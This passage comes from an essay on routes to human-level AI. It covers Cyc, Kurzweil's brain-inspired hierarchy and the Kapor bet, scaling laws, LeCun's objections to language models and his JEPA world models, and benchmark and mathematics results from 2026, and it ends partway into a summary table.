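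NELL therefore did learn by reading, but it fell well short of the general understanding that was supposed to follow. Its developers, Talukdar, Betteridge and colleagues, said only that it had achieved "some of the desired properties" of a never-ending learner. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, later acquired much broader knowledge without starting from a hand-built stock of it. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a general system would need a vast amount of knowledge and that reading would be the more efficient way to get it, but they were wrong to think that people had to write down common sense first.

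### Joining Cyc to a language model

By 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were arguing that systems like Cyc and chatbots could make up for each other's weaknesses. The chatbots of the time produced fluent answers on almost any subject but invented sources and contradicted themselves. ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each fact came from, but it handles English poorly and has gaps in its knowledge.

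They proposed five ways to combine the two. Cyc could check a language model's answers for false statements, or generate millions of common-sense sentences to train it on. It could also draw further conclusions from a conversation and supply an explanation that people could audit. A language model could translate English into Cyc's logical language, which would give Cyc a way to learn from text.

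In one small trial of the translation, Lenat and Marcus gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked nearly right at first, but it listed the date as what touched the object and left out the person. They thought it might still be close enough for Cyc to correct, and that correcting it could be easier than translating from English alone.

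One failed translation by an old model is little evidence either way, and today's models are far more capable. A proper test would give the same questions to a current language model with and without Cyc and compare the errors, but nobody appears to have published one. *Building Trustworthy AI* took up Lenat and Marcus's requirements in 2025, but it described Cyc as proprietary and complex and turned to a different form of common-sense reasoning. Cyc's value also becomes harder to prove as language models improve, because they make fewer of the mistakes it would have to correct.

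## Kurzweil's brain-like hierarchy for understanding language

Lenat thought people had to write down common sense before a machine could learn much by reading. Kurzweil expected a machine to learn from text once engineers had given it the right structure, which he thought they could find in the brain. In 2001 he had treated copying the brain and training neural networks to read as separate routes to human-level software. To copy a brain, engineers could start by scanning a frozen one, a thin slice at a time. Either way, only one machine would have to do the learning. His own team had spent years training a computer to recognise speech, and anyone could then load the trained patterns in seconds.

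Kurzweil's 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, combined the two routes. Engineers would copy a single method from the brain rather than every connection, then teach the resulting system by having it read.

### One mechanism, repeated

The theory concerns the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where people do most of their thinking. In the introduction to *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil argues that the neocortex repeats one basic mechanism for recognising, remembering and predicting patterns. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that there are about 300 million of these pattern recognisers, each made of roughly 100 neurons. He admitted that the idea of a single mechanism contradicted the assumption in much of neuroscience that different regions use different algorithms.

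Part of his evidence was that one brain region can take over another's work. In *About The Author*, a self-interview on the book's website, he points out that in people born blind, the area that normally detects edges and shading processes language instead. This is good evidence that the regions have a lot in common, but it doesn't show what algorithm they share.

Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain would take $10^{14}$ calculations per second, a figure he also uses in his 2024 book, and 20 billion bytes of memory. Each of the 300 million recognisers would then get about 330,000 calculations per second and 67 bytes, enough to store a short list of inputs and a few numbers about them. Moravec's memory estimate is 5,000 times larger because he allowed a byte for every connection between neurons.

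### From strokes to a phrase

Each recogniser represents one pattern, which is an ordered list of simpler patterns. A capital A, for example, consists of two slanting strokes and a crossbar. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil described recognisers that respond only to that crossbar. When such a recogniser detects one, it sends a high probability up to the recognisers for letters that have a crossbar. The recogniser for A then sends its result up to the recognisers for words such as APPLE, which send theirs up to the recognisers for phrases such as "apple pie".

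Predictions travel down the same hierarchy. After receiving A, P, P and L, the APPLE recogniser signals the E recognisers, which then need less evidence to respond.

Suppose the last letter is smudged, and its strokes fit an F three times as well as an E. Suppose also that after APPL the word level makes E 1,000 times more probable than F. If the smudge itself doesn't depend on the word, the two kinds of evidence multiply:

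$$\frac{P(\text{E})}{P(\text{F})} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 333$$

The system reads an E, although the strokes alone favoured F. If ink covers the letter completely, APPLE and APPLY both fit. The next word, PIE, makes "apple pie" more likely, so the phrase recogniser sends down a signal favouring APPLE, and the system can fill in the E without any visible strokes.

To implement this, Kurzweil proposed hierarchical hidden Markov models, which he had helped to develop for speech recognition. A hidden Markov model treats what a machine observes, such as a stretch of sound, as the product of a sequence of states it can't observe, such as the sounds a speaker intended. If the observations are $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the hidden states are $z_1,\dots,z_n$, following a fixed starting state $z_0$, then

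$$P(x,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,P(x_t\mid z_t)$$

The first factor is the probability that one state follows another, and the second measures how well the observation fits the state. The program searches for the states that make the product largest. In a hierarchical model, a state can be another complete model. For example, the state APPLE in a model of phrases runs a model of letters, in which the state A runs a model of strokes. Each recogniser also stores how important each input is, how long it usually lasts and how much that length varies, so a drawn-out vowel still counts as the same vowel.

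Somebody still has to decide what the levels of the hierarchy are. This is easy for strokes, letters and words, but Kurzweil also wanted recognisers for irony, beauty and humour, and nobody can list the simpler patterns that make up irony. He thought the brain builds these levels itself from experience. In *About The Author* he conceded that AI had not matched this ability, and that most hierarchical hidden Markov models had fairly fixed connections. The theory therefore left out much of what an engineer would need.

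### Teaching the hierarchy to read

In *How to Make a Mind*, an extract from the book, Kurzweil (2013) described how he would educate such a system. He thought it could learn only one or two levels at a time. He would start with networks that people had already trained to recognise speech, printed characters and the structure of language. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, gaining a level of understanding with each pass. This resembles Lenat's second stage, except that the system would learn its starting knowledge from examples instead of having people type it in.

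Kurzweil added parts that he thought the brain lacked. One would continually look for contradictions among the system's ideas and search the literature for ways to resolve them. Another would take open questions from one field and look for answers in others. He also wanted to attach something like Wolfram|Alpha, a program that calculates answers from hand-checked data. He didn't estimate how many levels human understanding needs or how long each would take to learn, so the plan alone doesn't support his 2029 forecast.

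### What Google built

Kurzweil later became an engineering director at Google, where his team worked on Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to emails. Another team had built the first version. *Smart Reply* (2016), by Anjuli Kannan and colleagues, describes that version, which used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a message word by word and carries information forward. People used its suggestions for 10% of the replies they wrote on phones in Google's Inbox app.

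Kurzweil was one of the authors of the paper on its replacement, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*. The new system turns an email $x$ into a list of numbers, $h_x$, and each possible reply $y$ into another list, $h_y$. To do this, it adds up learned numbers for the words and short word sequences in the text and passes the total through several layers of a neural network. The score for a reply is $S(x,y)=h_x\cdot h_y$, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the reply a person really sent, compared with replies to other emails:

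$$P(y\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{S(x,y)}}{\sum_k e^{S(x,y_k)}}$$

The system chooses from a fixed set of common replies, so it can calculate every $h_y$ in advance. Henderson and colleagues collected about 300 million pairs of emails and replies. When they gave the trained system the true reply mixed with 99 random ones, it ranked the true one first 52% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

In live use, people clicked on an early version's suggestions only 67% as often as on the LSTM's, partly because its replies were too long and specific. Favouring common replies raised this to 88%, and better training data and a new network structure raised it to 104%. The final version kept that rate while taking 1% of the LSTM's time.

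The paper cites *How to Create a Mind* and states that it adopts the book's hierarchical structure, but the resemblance is loose. According to VentureBeat (2017), the hierarchy had two layers. The first made a separate prediction from each feature of the email, such as its subject line, and the second combined them. Engineers chose these layers, whereas in Kurzweil's theory the hierarchy builds itself. The system had no hidden Markov models and sent no predictions down to lower levels. A single training process adjusted both layers together, although Kurzweil had expected such systems to learn roughly one level at a time.

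Strope and Kurzweil (2017) wrote in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* that the way people understand language had inspired Smart Reply's design, which seems a fair description. Smart Reply was useful and saved computing power in a clever way, but it could not compose a new sentence, and its success is little evidence that the theory of the neocortex is correct.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that Kurzweil's schedule was far too short. *Existential risk from AI*, a website that collects such arguments, reproduces their main claim that nobody can write the software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They thought a "complexity brake" would slow the search for that understanding, because as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge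 to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. Major insights also come at unpredictable times, so Allen and Greaves saw no reason to expect neuroscience to follow an exponential curve.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the argument by three possible sources of the software: a detailed science of the brain, a copy of a brain, or an equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045. They argued that copying a brain would require knowing how each part behaves, which a scan doesn't show, and that the complexity brake also applies to AI research.

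AI Impacts objected that these claims were too qualitative to support a date. Slow progress might still reach a distant goal by 2045, and Allen and Greaves measured neither the speed of progress nor the distance left. The complexity brake is also compatible with steady growth if people keep adding resources, as chipmakers did for decades.

Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had not answered its arguments. One of these was that the genome limits the brain's initial design to about 100 million bytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so recording even one byte for each would take a million times as much. Most of the detail must therefore come from repetition and learning.

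In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil compared the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate image generated by a six-character formula. The comparison shows a weakness in his argument, because a person who had only the image might take a very long time to find the formula. Similarly, the size of the genome limits how long a description of the brain's initial design needs to be, but not how long people will take to discover it.

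### Watson

Kurzweil also pointed to Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Allen called such systems "brittle" and said they could not generalise. In *About The Author*, Kurzweil answered that people also give nonsensical answers outside their own fields, and that Watson's field included the whole of Wikipedia. Watson had acquired its knowledge by processing 200 million pages of ordinary text in a matter of weeks, without anyone programming it fact by fact.

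Some critics said that Watson only calculated statistics and understood nothing. Kurzweil replied that the neocortex also weighs the probabilities of different interpretations, so by that standard people don't understand anything either. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that statistics can never amount to understanding, but it doesn't establish how much Watson understood. Kurzweil acknowledged Watson's limits. He estimated that it answered about 80% of *Jeopardy!* questions correctly, and thought it could not work out the themes of *A Tale of Two Cities* from the novel alone.

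Watson was also an awkward example for Kurzweil's theory, because it combined hundreds of different subsystems, while the theory proposes one mechanism repeated everywhere. Watson did support his more general claim that a machine could get broad knowledge from text.

Kurzweil answered the claim that software was hardly improving by citing a production-planning problem studied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. It would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000, which means the algorithms doubled in efficiency about once a year. That is impressive, but planning problems have exact answers, so researchers can easily tell which algorithm is better, and the example doesn't show how quickly software is improving at understanding language.

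### Who was right about the software

Allen and Greaves were wrong that the software would require a detailed science of cognition. Language models now converse, write programs and do mathematics, and their developers built them without one. Lincoln Cannon (2011) made a similar objection at the time in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He had brain scanning in mind, which contributed little to these models, but his argument also applies to training, which can find a method that works even when nobody can explain it.

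The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience well, but it slowed AI less than Allen and Greaves expected because AI researchers found a way around most of the problem.

Kurzweil was right that a machine could learn language from huge amounts of text, and that a simple mechanism could produce complicated abilities if engineers repeated it often enough. Today's language models stack many copies of one basic unit, but they are not hierarchical hidden Markov models and did not come from reverse-engineering the neocortex. His forecast that computers would read by the 2010s was fairly good if reading means answering questions from documents, which Watson could do in 2011. The understanding he had in mind came later, with language models.

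### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The \$20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (*Bet 1*, 2002).

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules for the test. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. Every candidate may invent a life story. The judges may not use machine intelligence to help them identify the computer.

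Even a perfect impersonator could fail this test. Suppose the judges can't tell the candidates apart, so each ranks them at random and labels only the lowest-ranked one a machine. Counting all the possible rankings gives the computer a 56% chance of passing. The rules require at least three trials in a session but leave open how many the computer must pass. With three trials, its chance of success is 92% if it must pass only one and 18% if it must pass all three.

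Kapor argued that people's bodies, senses and emotions shape their memories and their sense of who they are. A computer has no body, senses or emotions, so he thought a clever judge could expose it by asking about experiences that people share. He doubted that a machine could make up for this by reading.

The test measures only whether a machine can write convincingly about such experiences, and people have written a great deal about them. A machine that has learned from this writing can describe a toothache without having had one. Kapor's argument would be stronger if the test required the machine to feel something. It still has some force in a two-hour test, because the machine has to keep an invented life consistent while a judge looks for mistakes.

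Kurzweil also wrote that a machine would have to hide much of its ability to pass as human, since anyone who displayed Watson's knowledge would obviously not be human. Passing therefore takes some acting skill, which has little to do with whether a machine can do human work.

Several experiments have used much easier tests. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test after fooling a third of the judges in five-minute chats. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. He expected many more dubious claims before a machine really passed.

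Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a more careful experiment in their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. This is strong evidence that a language model can seem human in a short conversation. Under the bet's rules, each judge gets two hours with each candidate, and a committee with a representative from each side picks the judges.

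The bet runs until the end of 2029 and appears to be unsettled. Kurzweil can call an early session if he provides a computer and the money, but the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029. In 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a separate question about a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges, the median forecast was April 2029, which implies only somewhat better than even odds that an AI will pass by the end of that year.

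## Large language models as a route from text to general ability

Developers train large language models to predict the next piece of text, without Lenat's hand-written knowledge or Kurzweil's hierarchy copied from the brain. As the predictions improve, the models usually become more capable. The improvement in prediction follows a regular curve, so people can forecast it. Forecasting which abilities the models will gain, or whether those abilities will amount to human-level AI, is much harder.

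### Learning by prediction

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when $p = 1$ and grows as $p$ shrinks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over a huge amount of text.

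The invented probabilities below illustrate how knowledge lowers the loss on the last word of the sentence "Dante was born in Florence".

| What the model has learned | Probability of "Florence" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A place or a date usually follows "born in" | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Dante was Italian | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Dante was born in Florence | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Nobody labels Dante as a person or Florence as a city, but a model can't reliably get from the second row to the third without storing the fact in some form.

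Prediction also favours general rules, because a model has too few parameters to memorise everything it reads. There are 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers, and most rarely appear in print, but a model that has learned to add can predict the answer to all of them. Similarly, if the sentence after Lenat's about the horse, the barn and the wet head begins "The animal's wet head", a model that has learned which things have heads will predict the rest better.

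A model trained only to predict text gets the lowest loss by matching what people tend to write. This is a weakness because, if most authors repeat a mistake, the model should repeat it too.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention compares tokens with one another and moves information between the relevant ones. After "Dante was born in", it can combine information from "Dante" and "born". The last layer produces a list of numbers $h$, and the model calculates

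$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final loss with the equation

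$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

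Google DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute but divided it differently. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(2.8\times10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3\times10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 \approx 1.99$$

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

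The smaller model has the lower loss because it was trained on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, whereas earlier work had recommended using most extra compute for larger models.

The published numbers were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the equation, getting $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding $\beta$ to 0.28 had made the fit worse. With the new values, the losses are about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which halves the gap between them. The practical advice still holds, since the refitted equation recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used.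 *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust.

The correction matters more to someone extending the curve. Chinchilla was 0.25 above the lowest possible loss according to the published fit, but only 0.16 above according to the new one.

### Why a falling loss does not date an ability

A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would take a hundred times the compute to train, and the refitted equation predicts a loss of 1.89. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years. A forecaster can therefore estimate when a model will reach that loss, but the equation does not predict what the model will be able to do.

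A model's loss is a poor guide to its particular abilities, partly because the loss is an average over all text. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000, and acquiring it raises the probability of the right token from 0.001 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by 6.8, but the average falls by less than 0.001. The ability could therefore appear without visibly changing the loss curve, and a drop of the same size could have some other cause.

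Some tasks require many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden breakthrough if researchers record only whether the whole task succeeded. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) summarises a long dispute over whether the abilities of large models can be predicted from small ones. Some researchers found that they could not, while others blamed the choice of metric and said better metrics made prediction possible.

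Better metrics help, but performance on specific tasks is still hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, got worse or showed no clear trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment. For example, performance on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho thought better methods might eventually make these predictions reliable.

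*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work with a more encouraging result for forecasters. Models with the same loss had similar abilities, even when their designs differed, as long as they had trained on the same data. But developers keep changing the data. Even if loss reliably predicted test scores, forecasters would still have to decide which loss or score counts as human-level AI.

### Measuring what a model knows

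*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of the knowledge stored in language models. The test turned facts from four sources, including Wikidata and a collection of common-sense statements, into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". It measured how highly each model ranked the right answer among about 21,000 words. The models got no extra training for the task.

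The best language model that Petroni and colleagues tested was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters trained to predict hidden words anywhere in a sentence. On a set of 305 general questions, its top ten answers included the right one 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a system trained specifically for such work. Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower limit on the models' factual knowledge, since a model might contain a fact but fail to produce it because of the question's wording.

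The scores could also be too high, because a model could guess some answers, such as an Italian birthplace for someone with an Italian-sounding name. Other researchers therefore removed the easily guessed facts. In results reported in *CoLAKE* (2020), this cut the top score for first-choice answers from 32.5% to 23.3% on one group of facts and from 11.4% to 5.7% on another. Even so, the models had clearly stored many facts that nobody had entered by hand.

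In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn how a world works rather than only a list of facts about it. They trained a small transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello, using sequences of moves that included neither the board nor the rules. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out the position of the pieces from the transformer's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when it used an untrained transformer. When the researchers changed the internal numbers to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to suit it, so learning to predict moves had produced a representation of the board that the transformer used.

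Good prediction doesn't always have this result. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and different samples implied different laws. It had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits. Both experiments used small models trained on a single subject, so they don't settle what the largest language models have learned.

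### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is probably the best-known critic of the language-model route. He expects machines to match people in every domain eventually, but he thinks language models lack essential parts of intelligence. He called the industry's bet on them "complete BS" in remarks reported by Brown University (2026).

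His best-known argument concerns compounding errors. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. LeCun concluded that this problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

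The formula assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens can't correct them. People also make mistakes when working on long problems, but they go back and correct them. If a model corrected 99% of its errors, the effective error rate in the example would fall to 0.001%, and a 10,000-token answer would be correct 90% of the time. The argument therefore depends on how well a model can find its own mistakes.

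LeCun also objected that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question, and that it doesn't search for a good answer before it starts writing. He compared this to the automatic replies people give when they are distracted.

A separate argument is that text contains too little information about the world. In 2024 LeCun estimated that a large model trained on about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

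$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^7) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}$$

This is more than 50 times as much data. By July 2026, he was estimating all the text on the internet at about $10^{14}$ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. With that figure, the child takes in only about 12 times as much data.

Counting bytes is a poor way to compare text with vision. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman suggested that language is already highly compressed and might contain enough information to build a model of the world. Visual data is highly redundant, because each moment looks almost the same as the one before. People born blind receive almost no visual data, yet they develop general intelligence. LeCun replied that intelligence has to be grounded in some environment, which could be simulated, and that most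 human knowledge comes from interacting with the world. Blind children interact with the world through touch and movement, so their example weakens the byte comparison more than it weakens LeCun's view of learning.

In practice, developers could also run short of text. At two bytes per token, $10^{14}$ bytes is about 50 trillion tokens. Under the refitted scaling law, a model trained once on each token would have a loss of at least 1.84, however many parameters it had. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around the shortage by training models on data that the models generate as they act in simulations and in the real world.

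### The architecture LeCun proposes

LeCun wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A machine could then plan by trying out actions in the model and choosing the ones that lead to its goal. In 2024 he proposed combining the world model with separate modules for perception, memory, choosing actions and measuring how bad a situation is. The machine would plan at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level would plan to reach the airport, and lower levels would work out how to leave the office and find a taxi.

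The world model would learn mainly from video, which is harder to predict than text. The set of possible next tokens is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun points out that when a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of a carpet it hasn't seen yet.

His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers that can leave out unpredictable details, and a second network predicts the next list instead of the next image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, give a simple version. If $o_t$ is the image at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action, then

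$$z_t = \text{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \text{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda R(Z)$$

The first term is the prediction error. If it were the only term, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same numbers, which would be useless. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, prevents this by pushing the numbers for different images towards a bell-shaped spread.

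To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal, tries many random sequences of actions in the model and keeps the ones that end closest to the goal. It then generates variations on those and repeats the search. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors accumulate over long sequences, so their program carries out only the first few actions before checking the real situation and planning again. LeCun's preferred design therefore also has a compounding-error problem, which it reduces by checking against the world. Language models can do the same when they have something to check against.

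LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained vision systems, and it detects physically implausible events in video. Its tasks are simple simulations, such as pushing a block into position.

The largest tests have used V-JEPA 2, a model that Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained at Meta, where LeCun then worked (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). It has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. After training on another 62 hours of robot video, it could control robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), reports that V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a method that generates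 the pixels. That is much faster, but still very slow for a robot.

V-JEPA 2 struggled with harder tasks. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes six robot tasks with 20 trials each, including opening a drawer with a cup in the way and putting rings in the right order. The version of V-JEPA 2 for controlling robots succeeded in 24 of the 120 trials, even after further training on the researchers' own robot. Their new method succeeded in 26 before practising on the robot and in 64 afterwards. This is progress, but the new method still failed in nearly half the trials. It is far from being able to clear a dinner table, LeCun's example of something a ten-year-old can do and machines can't yet.

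Other developers are building world models that do generate images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer that can produce up to a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. The company reports that the model improves with more training compute. These results weaken LeCun's claim that generating video is a dead end, although realistic video doesn't prove that a robot can use the model to plan.

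### Training after prediction

After training a model to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model then learns what works instead of what people usually write. LeCun also argued that paying experts to supply example answers becomes ridiculously expensive, because there is no end to the questions people might ask. Automatic scoring removes much of that cost, but only for tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics.

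Reinforcement learning depends on the model's earlier training in predicting text. A network without that training would almost never produce a correct proof by chance, so there would be almost no successes to reinforce. Training in prediction makes the model good enough for some of its attempts to succeed.

Checking also helps after training. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a program can check the answers, 5,000 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance of finding a correct one. Models can also use tools, such as search engines and calculators, instead of relying on what they have stored.

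Long reasoning addresses the objection that a model does only a fixed amount of computing per token. The model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers, so it can use more computing on a harder question. If it has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, its calculation can pass through up to a million layers in sequence.

Developers can partly address the narrowness of text by converting images into tokens and giving them to a language model along with the words. In 2024, LeCun called such additions "hacks" because the systems had not been trained on video and did not understand simple physics.

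In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and use another network to choose the best. He calls this a primitive form of search and describes such systems as "no longer pure LLMs". He would rather search among abstract representations than strings of words. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because his claim that a pure language model can't reach human level could be true even if a language model with extra training, tools and search reaches it. A forecaster needs to estimate when the first human-level system of any kind will arrive.

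### The results of late 2026

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Long Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, made up of expert-level questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. A model needs very broad knowledge to do this well, but because Claude Fable 5.2 used tools, its score doesn't measure stored knowledge alone.

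ARC-AGI-3 is closer to LeCun's concerns. It puts a player into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

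These scores are strong evidence that systems built on language models can learn the rules of a new environment and plan in it. But the games are far simpler than a kitchen, and the 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows that performance depends heavily on the software around the model.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first but recalled that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities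 certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

According to LeCun's formula, such a proof would be almost impossible. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an irreparable error, the whole proof would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. The formula fails here because Lean finds the errors and the model can try again. The result overturns LeCun's 2024 judgement that language models are no good at reasoning and mathematics, at least for models with later training and a checker. It doesn't refute his argument about unchecked text, since he had agreed that computers can check proofs. Genewein and colleagues list other successes, such as a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch.

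None of the results from 2026 came from language prediction alone.

| Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| BERT-large fills gaps in factual sentences (2019) | Text prediction alone |
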